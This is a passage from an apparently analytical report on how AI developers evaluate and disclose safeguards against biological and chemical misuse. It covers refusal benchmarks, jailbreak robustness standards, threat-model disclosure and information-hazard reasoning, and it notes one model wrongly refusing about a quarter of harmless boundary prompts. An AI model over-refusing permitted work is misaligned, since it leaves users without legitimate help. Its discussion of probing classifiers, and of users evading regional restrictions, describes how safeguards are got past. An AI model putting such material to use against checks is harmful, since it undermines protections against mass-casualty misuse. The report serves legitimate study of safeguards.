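But the conclusion depends on assumptions the developer chooses. In the invented example from the previous section, society tolerates 50 expected deaths a year from the model. Suppose two companies both have safeguards that stop 98 per cent of attempts. A company that assumes an uplift of 1.4 would calculate 40 remaining deaths and release its model, while one that assumes 2.62 would calculate 162 and hold its model back. The Active Site trial is compatible with both assumptions, so neither company would be making an obvious mistake, and both could call their argument strong.

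Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It proposes that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It thinks this will probably work best if those third parties govern all the relevant developers, and if countries that regulate use similar standards of evidence. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements. This would make the judgements more consistent, but the reviewers would still need a shared idea of how much extra risk counts as "significant".

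### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report meant to make safeguards easier to compare. It makes seven recommendations under four principles. The report covers only biology and has not gone through formal peer review.

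Two of the recommendations follow from the principle of comparability across companies. Developers should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block. They should also report, in a standard form, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass.

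SecureBio's BioTIER is a candidate for the shared benchmark. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides its prompts into 398 that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Both groups are scored, so a developer can't do well with a model that refuses everything. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. The top scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 per cent of them but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so this result doesn't show that the model refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

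BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks or grade how useful an answer would be to an attacker, so it can't supply the robustness results that GovAI wants. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the Minimal Standard for robustness used by the testing organisation FAR.AI. A model fails this standard if jailbreaks from a set of widely accessible types reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

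GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguard requirements rise as uplift increases within a capability tier, and to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Current capability labels don't show these changes. OpenAI's main models have stayed at High through large gains in capability, even though greater uplift requires stronger safeguards, as in the worked example. Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, but this minimum does not rise as its models become more capable.

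Safeguards can also change without a new model. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. Its refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5 per cent to 73.5 per cent, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts changed little. They attribute this to changes Google made to the safeguards after release. A report written at launch would have been out of date by July.

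To preserve legitimate science, GovAI recommends trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if a developer relaxes the model's restrictions. The practical details are still unsettled. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offers guidance on sorting tools by risk, deciding who counts as a legitimate user and verifying users' identities. Marshall and colleagues point out that users may share their credentials, and that intentions are harder to check than identities.

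### Why one rating per model misleads

Finally, GovAI recommends reporting on each major way of offering a model, since the same model may come with different safeguards. For example, a company might offer one model through a public app, an API (a programming interface that other businesses build on) and a trusted-access tier for vetted biologists. The API might have looser filters than the app because business customers complained about blocked requests, and the trusted tier might have looser filters still.

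In the worked example, 50 attackers would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards. Suppose they all try the same route and, for simplicity, that blocking a given share of dangerous requests stops the same share of attackers.

| Route | Attackers kept out by vetting | Dangerous requests blocked | Expected deaths a year that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | None | 98% | 40 |
| API | None | 94% | 120 |
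| Trusted access | 99% | 30% | 14 |

If the company tested only the app, it could truthfully report that its safeguards block 98 per cent of dangerous requests, which is enough to stay below 50 deaths. But attackers can choose the API, where three times as many would get through. If 80 per cent of requests came through the app, 19 per cent through the API and 1 per cent through the trusted tier, the average block rate across the routes would be about 96.6 per cent. That would make the model's safeguards look slightly too weak, although the app's are adequate and the API's miss the target by a wide margin.

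Rating the model by its weakest filter would also give the wrong answer. The trusted tier blocks the fewest requests but leaves the least risk, because vetting keeps almost every attacker out. But if vetting kept out 90 per cent of attackers instead of 99 per cent, the tier's remaining deaths would rise from 14 to 140, making it the most dangerous of the three.

GovAI notes that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release. A company could therefore know precisely how well its filters work but have little more than a guess about its vetting, even though the safety of the trusted tier depends on that vetting.

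GovAI sketches a way to combine the results for these parts into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against particular kinds of attacker. The app in the example might get a level that is adequate against novices but not against a funded team. The trusted tier might keep novices out entirely and still do badly against a scientist with genuine credentials and harmful intentions. The public would learn more from such a level than from a single percentage. But someone would have to decide how far good vetting can make up for weak filters and which level is needed against each kind of attacker, and both decisions require a threat model.

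### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

The same threat model should also determine which of a model's abilities a company tests. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) sets out what a company should disclose about such tests. Its first version, presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. It leaves trials with human participants and open-ended attempts to misuse a model for later, though it gives some preliminary advice on the trials.

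The project started from an earlier checklist by team member Luca Righetti of GovAI. The three lead authors expanded it separately, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent company reports, so that the team could find and clarify wording that readers interpreted differently.

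The finished standard has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the test's relevance to a threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's full ability, how the model scored, how people scored on the same test, and how the company interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives; for example, a company that used a model to grade the answers doesn't have to describe human graders. As a result, only 23 criteria apply to a test with model grading and a human comparison group.

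A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and zero for the rest. For half a point on the threat model, a company must describe the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI abilities that would help, and say which ability each test measures. For the full point, it must also link each test to a specific threat model and justify why the test is a good measure of the relevant ability.

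McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer, in which the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Their main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique, so the developer tests whether the model can solve laboratory problems at the level of someone with a PhD. A reader can see why the test matters and could object that the group is too poor or the test too easy. The description would give an attacker very little help.

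Under some of the other criteria, a company has to state which safeguards were on during a test, because a model that refused the questions may look less capable than it is. It should also say how it expects the model's performance to improve over the following months, and how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release. It has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion and, for full marks, whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

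STREAM lets a company omit sensitive details from its report without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers have to trust the outside body on those details, but they at least know that someone other than the company has seen them.

However, a high score shows only that readers have enough information to criticise the tests. A company could earn one by reporting bad tests thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The score also reflects only what appears in the model report itself, even if the missing details are available elsewhere. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025. The Frontier Model Forum has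 proposed its own reporting scheme in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

### Work at the official standards bodies

The American standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, have done some preparatory work. The Frontier Model Forum commented in September 2024 on NIST's draft guidance for managing misuse of dual-use models, in December 2024 on a request for information about the safety of chemical and biological models, and in September 2025 on NIST's outline of a standard for testing and evaluating AI. A request for information sets no requirements, and a general testing standard could specify how developers should measure a model without specifying what result they need.

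The international standards body ISO has a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers an organisation's processes and sets no level of protection against weapons misuse. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are mainly writing standards for the uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. None of these bodies appears to have a formal standard specifying how robust CBRN safeguards must be.

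Governments have moved faster on tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. It is part of a consortium that covers all four CBRN classes, which FAR.AI leads and which includes GovAI. CAISI had given SecureBio an earlier contract. NTI and Concordia AI have also started a working group on biological evaluations, with SecureBio as technical adviser and members from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

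The same few organisations are involved in several of these projects. Staff from SecureBio, GovAI and METR helped write STREAM, and SecureBio and GovAI are now helping to build the European tests. This overlap could make it easier to turn the voluntary proposals into a common official standard, but it also means that few people outside the group are checking its assumptions. Industry also funds some of the group's work. Several AI companies helped pay to develop BioTIER, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

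### How the standards compare

The standards only partly complement each other. STREAM calls for a threat model but sets no requirement for safeguards. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has a clear failure criterion but is the same for every model, regardless of its uplift, so passing it doesn't show that the safeguards are strong enough for the threat. Anthropic's recommendation comes closest to connecting the threat model to the safeguards, but whoever judges the argument must decide what "strong" means.

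| Standard | Pass mark | What it measures | Who checks | Must the threat model be shown? | Weapon classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, safeguard documents | None | Types of safeguard and ways to test them | Each developer, sometimes with outside testers | No | All four in the mitigations report; biological in the taxonomy and the agents brief |
| Anthropic, industry-wide recommendations | A "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed | The quality of the developer's case | Third parties, if Anthropic's proposal is adopted | Anthropic's own risk reports must describe it, with redactions allowed | Chemical and biological |
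| GovAI, proposed common standard | None yet; "safeguard levels" in outline | Dangerous and harmless requests blocked, and robustness, for each deployment | Evaluators, under a preliminary framework | Not a separate recommendation, though the levels refer to types of attacker | Biological |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | None for safety; a score for reporting | Disclosure about capability tests, on 28 criteria | Any reader, with an outside body for withheld details | Yes: attacker, route and relevant AI abilities | Chemical and biological |
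| Marshall and colleagues, BioTIER | None | Dangerous prompts refused and harmless ones answered | SecureBio, through a public tracker | No | Biological |
| Timm and colleagues, Minimal Standard | Yes: no reliable jailbreak of the listed types | Robustness to widely accessible jailbreaks | FAR.AI | No | All four, plus explosives and cyberattacks |

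## What companies publish and what they withhold

STREAM and GovAI's proposal are voluntary, so each company chooses how much of the reasoning behind its safeguards to publish. What the public needs to see depends on the company's argument. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, points out that a company can argue either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe despite having them. Readers can assess the first argument by looking at the company's capability tests, but for the second they also need to know how the safeguards work, who has tried to get past them and which attackers they would stop.

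### The shift to relying on safeguards

Until the spring of 2025, companies argued that their models were too weak to be dangerous. By August, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. From then on, all four companies' safety claims depended on blocking misuse through their own services and on keeping extremists from stealing the models' weights.

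Stein-Perlman found that the four companies disclosed very different amounts about how they did this. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable outlines of their classifiers and decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about safeguards and didn't even mention that classifiers block dangerous answers. xAI said that it had deployed "filters" for Grok 4 but didn't explain what they were. It also said that, even without the filters, its models answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1 per cent when testers used a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct requests about making a well-known chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards that still worked where they mattered.

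The companies disclosed even less about security. OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of theft but not which thieves it could keep out. xAI claimed that a motivated non-state actor could not steal its critical model information, but gave no reasons. Google DeepMind claimed only the second of RAND's five security levels. Stein-Perlman believed the claim but considered that level too low. Anthropic named the groups it defended against, including organised criminals and corporate spies. None of the four discussed whether a more capable thief, such as a state, might steal a model that later spreads to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

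Stein-Perlman doesn't think misuse through a company's own service is among the larger dangers of AI. He examines these safeguards mainly because they are easier to get right than the ones future models will need, so how a company handles them shows whether it is being honest and on track. On that view, a company that publishes almost nothing may still have adequate safeguards today, but it has given outsiders little reason to trust it with harder problems later.

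### How much the test reports reveal

The older argument, that a model is too weak to be dangerous, was also hard to check. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight developers in June 2025 for the research organisation Epoch AI. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four of its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 were less comprehensive.

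Benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could interpret the publicly described ones because they could look at sample questions, but models were already close to the maximum score on most of these benchmarks. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out complications of real laboratory work.

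For most of the other evaluations, readers could not tell what a score meant. In its planning trial for Opus 4, Anthropic described five times the internet group's score as a sign of "significant additional risk". That group scored 25 per cent, which puts the level at 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not say whether a plan could score more than 100.

Ho and Berg accept that companies have reason to hide some details of a weapons-planning test. But they doubt that this explains every omission, because an attacker would gain little from knowing the range of possible scores or who did the testing. They also note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Outside testers don't have that incentive, but they tested less often, and some did not name the models.

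Despite these complaints, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. The evaluations did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon, but they did not rule it out either.

Some of the review is now out of date. Two months after it appeared, xAI began to describe its safeguards, though in little detail. Ho and Berg wanted laboratory trials with people, and Active Site has since carried one out. Of the three most common benchmarks, Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's virology test the most informative, partly because it targets tacit knowledge. It was also the only one of the three that models had not largely mastered, but by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring almost three times the expert baseline on a virology test. Their warning that a high score is hard to interpret matters more now that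 scores have risen.

Three reports from spring 2025 show how the omissions can mislead. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed of GovAI and two of STREAM's creators, McCaslin and Righetti, applied the standard's criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports predate STREAM, so no company was breaking a standard it had accepted.

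Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met or partly met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

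OpenAI tested o3 on an easier form of SecureBio's virology test, with only one correct answer to each question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent, which looked like no progress. On the harder form that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had said which form it used but not how the choice might affect the result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and his colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

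The criteria that nobody met included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. A company can black out part of an example question if publishing it in full would be dangerous. The three models are long out of date, but thezvi's question about Mythos 5.2 suggests that the last omission has persisted.

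### How the companies compare

The table compares disclosures about tests and safeguards. The age of the sources favours Anthropic, because much of its column comes from the February 2026 risk report, while the other companies' columns rely heavily on sources from 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Individuals and small groups for known weapons; expert-backed teams for novel ones (February 2026) | Novices making known threats (May 2025); four scenarios for the next level in preparation (November 2026) | Actors with few resources seeking mass casualties (May 2025) | Chemical and biological misuse; theft by a motivated non-state actor (August 2025) |
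| Evaluation method | Ten biological evaluations of Opus 4 (May 2025) | Four biological evaluations of o3 and o4-mini (April 2025); open-ended sessions with two experts (November 2026) | Mostly benchmarks (June 2025) | Nothing published (June 2025) |
| Result that would trigger safeguards | A planning score 2.8 times the internet group's (May 2025) | None given; High rating was a precaution (August 2025) | No concrete result given (June 2025) | – |
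| Safeguard design | Classifiers, user vetting, monitoring and weight security (February 2026) | Outline of a plan based on classifiers (August 2025) | Almost no description (August 2025) | Unexplained "filters" (August 2025) |
| Robustness evidence | No public universal jailbreak known for over six months (February 2026) | Some evidence from its own testing (August 2025); outside refusal tests (November 2026) | None from the company (August 2025); outside refusal tests (July 2026) | Its own refusal figures (August 2025) |
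| Notable gap | An entire appendix withheld (February 2026) | Which thieves its security would stop (August 2025) | How robust the safeguards are (August 2025) | Reasons for its security claim (August 2025) |

The dash marks a point the published comparisons don't cover. Meta is not in the table because it was not among the four companies that had announced possible dangerous capabilities by August 2025. Until then, it had mainly disclosed evaluations, including a text-based uplift trial for Llama 3.

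Stein-Perlman observed that companies had come to rely on safeguards, and this is still true of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI still rated its newest models High in November 2026. In February, Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". That judgement depended heavily on the safeguards around its strongest models.

For novel weapons, however, Anthropic was still using the older argument in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team, and the only protection it listed against this threat was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". By September the company was less sure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but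 that the company can no longer offer the same assurance about current ones. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology. It now says that its models are probably below the threshold for novel weapons, and restricts them in case that judgement is wrong.

His complaint that some companies disclose almost nothing is harder to update, because the evidence on Google DeepMind's and xAI's own disclosures ends in August 2025. Outside testing has filled part of the gap for Google DeepMind. SecureBio measured the jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals between May and July 2026. Such tests can show how often a model refuses, but not which attackers the company had in mind or how much risk it was willing to accept.

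### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company's frontier safety framework ought to answer those questions, since it sets out in advance how much risk the company will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, graded twelve of them in December 2025. SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores.

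Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the companies were compared with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better without developing new methods.

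Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a stated reason.

SaferAI graded companies' written documents rather than their practices, and it checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. A company with good private practices and a short public document would score badly. The benchmark was also largely SaferAI's own, because Siméon Campos, who worked on the grading, had proposed it with colleagues earlier in the year.

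Anthropic's score of 34 per cent applies to a policy that the company rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its threat models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The reports should help on disclosure, but the rewrite also dropped the pledge to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do, so the new policy would not necessarily score higher overall.

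The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI describes the index as using 33 indicators in six domains and covering many practices besides the frameworks. Readers can therefore infer little about a company's weapons safeguards from its overall grade.

### A private list behind a public threshold

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contains the clearest example of a company withholding part of a threat model. Its threshold for known weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, but that it maintained "a current list of specific CBRN capabilities of concern", any of which would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with organisations such as government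 AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

The public therefore had a general description of the threshold, while Anthropic kept the specific version private. This mattered because the policy described the threshold in two ways. Its main table referred to helping someone "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while an appendix referred to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Only the appendix clearly covered a model that could help someone make a weapon but not use it. The list might have shown which reading Anthropic applied, but outsiders could not find out.

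Anthropic said in the policy that it planned to share the list, but the policy does not show whether it did. Anthropic also did not promise that any recipient would publish an opinion on the list. One of the two intended recipients was an industry body, so competitors might have learned something about the threshold that independent researchers could not.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not mention the list. The company may have dropped it, or may still keep it without saying so. Anthropic still gives selected people more detail than the public. For models that cross the novel-weapons threshold, it promises to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. The public gets the risk reports, in which Anthropic marks what it has removed. The contents page of the February report lists one item only as "Appendix redacted", between appendices on levels of protection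 and on the security of model weights, so readers cannot tell whether it concerns biology.

Sometimes a report lacks detail because the company has not yet done the analysis. Anthropic admitted in the same report that it had not developed detailed threat models for novel weapons. Without that admission, a reader could easily have assumed that the company was withholding a fuller analysis.

### The September 2026 misuse report

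Anthropic's most detailed disclosure about actual users came in its threat intelligence report of September 2026. The 154-page report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons.

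The cases involved working scientists. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and later configured it to send biology requests to less restrictive models from other companies.

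Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models. In a third case, Claude Opus 5, released that summer, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The remaining cases concerned toxins. A state-supported researcher built a system for designing molecules based on venoms, aiming for both paralysing and pain-relieving effects. Someone working for a national programme redesigned toxins by computer and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

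These accounts give a better idea of how safeguards perform against real users than a refusal rate does. Classifiers blocked some requests and sent others to weaker models, but they did not prevent the grant application from being drafted. Anthropic found no biological misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. However, it chose the cases because they were notable, and it does not say how many others it found or how many it may have missed. The cases show that trained scientists seek this kind of help, but they cannot be used to estimate the number of attackers or the share of attempts that safeguards stop.

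Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended, and states, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same experiments could help produce a vaccine or give early warning of a natural pandemic. Even a scientist's honest account of the work might not reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

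The company also argues that sophisticated users hide their purpose behind plausible research. This is reasonable, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because a well-disguised weapons project would look much like an innocent one. Anthropic relied partly on context, such as the link to a military institute and the efforts to get around its regional restrictions. The military link is more informative, since a scientist with no interest in weapons might also evade the restrictions to use a better model than those available locally.

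Readers cannot weigh this evidence themselves. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying scientists who may be innocent could expose them to harm. It says it also withheld the specific biological agents and research techniques, yet its case descriptions name several viruses and outline some of the methods. Those details could help an attacker more than a country's name would, so the company does not seem to have applied its own rule consistently.

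At least one outsider, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before publication, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, which goes further than Anthropic's description. The newspaper's excerpt of his comments does not mention access to the underlying conversations.

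Press accounts differed in the same way. Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* referred to research that could aid weapons development. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said scientists had used the models to develop such weapons, a claim Anthropic had not made.

If Weber is right, the cases are closer to the threat of novel weapons than to the threshold for known weapons, which describes a novice with a science degree. The cases involve trained people with laboratories, some of whom have state support. In February, the only protection Anthropic listed against such attackers was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

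## Which details help an attacker and which help the public judge

When a company withholds part of a threat model, it usually says that the details could help an attacker. This is clearly true of some details but doubtful for others. A threat model may name a pathogen and identify the laboratory step where a chatbot would help most. It may also describe the attackers as a small group in which one person has a science degree, and estimate how many such groups exist. The company may have a good reason to withhold the pathogen and the laboratory step, but that reason may not apply to the description of the group or the estimate.

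### How true information can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted these risks partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because someone could use it directly. A general idea can be dangerous without any data, since a capable team can work out the details. Showing that something is possible can also make others more likely to achieve it. Experts can create an attention hazard even by singling out published facts, because an attacker who learns which of the many ways to do harm experts fear most can skip much of the search.

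A threat model can do harm in three ways. It can point to a route that attackers have neglected. It can confirm that a route works, for example if the company reports that testers got through a difficult step with the AI model's help. It can also show what the safeguards don't cover, which Bostrom would call an enemy hazard because the information makes an adversary stronger.

Very little detail is enough to create an attention hazard. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) quotes a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. AI companies give the same kind of public warning when they announce that a model could help a novice make a known weapon. Withholding the rest of the threat model doesn't remove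 that hazard. The companies have accepted it, presumably because nobody could judge their safeguards if they kept the danger itself secret.

How much a detail helps an attacker depends on what they already have. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is more hazardous if it is hard to find and few other pieces are missing. It may be especially useful if it replaces something the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. Lewis and colleagues reserve the highest level of concern for information that adds significantly to what is already widely available. The same idea, applied to AI models, is called uplift.

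Whether to hide an easy fact also depends on the type of attacker. A few sophisticated attackers probably know the easy facts already or would soon find them, so publishing those facts does little harm. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy fact may be worth hiding, because some of them would never find it on their own. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background. By this reasoning, the company has more reason to hide simple facts in that threat model than in its model for expert teams, where mainly the hard pieces need protection.

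Bakerlee and Alexanian use a deliberately contrived example to estimate the added risk from publishing too early. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. If someone publishes it today, the world faces the threat for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. They describe this as an extra 2.5 percentage points of total risk. By their own figures, though, the total rises by 2.5 per cent, which is much less than 2.5 percentage points if the total is small. Even so, the example shows why the fact that a dangerous design will eventually become known is a weak excuse for publishing it now.

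Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom doesn't try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and he warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers, sometimes by publishing it in full and sometimes by checking who gets access.

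### When hiding a defence works

Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers have to assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

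By this standard, a classifier is weak if it stops blocking dangerous requests once attackers know that it exists and roughly how it works. But Kerckhoffs was concerned with defences that their owners can redesign, and nobody can redesign the human body to resist a weapon after someone publishes a way to make it. His principle therefore offers little guidance on whether to publish such methods.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of the model he published in 2004, law professor Peter Swire asks when hiding a defence helps. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but anyone who sees or hears about the fall will walk round it. Hiding therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt, and they don't share what they learn. Swire reduces these conditions to how closely each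 attack resembles a first attack. A hidden camera keeps working for longer than the pit because attackers can pass it many times without learning that it is there.

The 2004 version also considers what disclosure does for defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it might teach them how to fix a weakness or alert others who have the same one. Combining the effects on attackers and defenders gives four cases, shown here with examples from AI safeguards:

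| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain: facts that everyone already has | Open source: how long testers needed to get past a model's safeguards |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military: a weapon route with no available countermeasure | Information sharing: a weakness in DNA screening that suppliers could fix |

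### A weapons plot and a public chatbot

A biological weapons plot fits the conditions for secrecy fairly well. Plots are rare and each takes months. Members of a group that fails may go to prison, and they have good reason not to publish what went wrong. Disclosure also does little for defenders who can't fix the weakness it reveals. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that engineers can usually patch a software flaw with some effort, but a weakness in biological defences is often vastly harder to fix. Swire similarly argues that once defenders of a computer system have fixed everything they can, describing a remaining flaw only informs attackers.

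The fit isn't perfect, because a group can practise in private and learn from each failed experiment without alerting anyone. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate, and said that surveillance seemed the one clear case for secrecy. If attackers learn a lot from private practice, hiding a route achieves less than defenders expect. But practice mostly teaches a group about the route it has already chosen. The group may never discover a better one, so hiding that better route still helps.

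A public chatbot is close to the opposite case. Anyone can send hundreds of messages at almost no cost, the reply usually shows at once whether an attempt worked, and people can post successful jailbreaks online. Swire saw the same pattern in firewalls and mass-market software. If each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of finding a gap in the safeguards, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and hiding the general design of the classifiers would hardly slow that person down.

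A company has more control over a chatbot than over software it has sold. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) quotes Swire's reply that attackers can't always try repeatedly when a program runs on someone else's system. If the company closed the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of finding a gap in this example would fall to about 18 per cent, at least until they opened another account. Account monitoring also resembles the hidden camera, since users don't see what it flags. The company therefore has a good reason to keep its detection rules secret, but a much weaker reason to conceal how well the whole system held up against testers.

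Working jailbreaks need more protection than test scores. Network security experts interviewed by Swire suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script they don't understand and get stuck when one step fails. The novices in the companies' threat models might often get stuck in the same way, so a company should withhold a jailbreak method until it has fixed the weakness. But it can report, without revealing the method, that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak.

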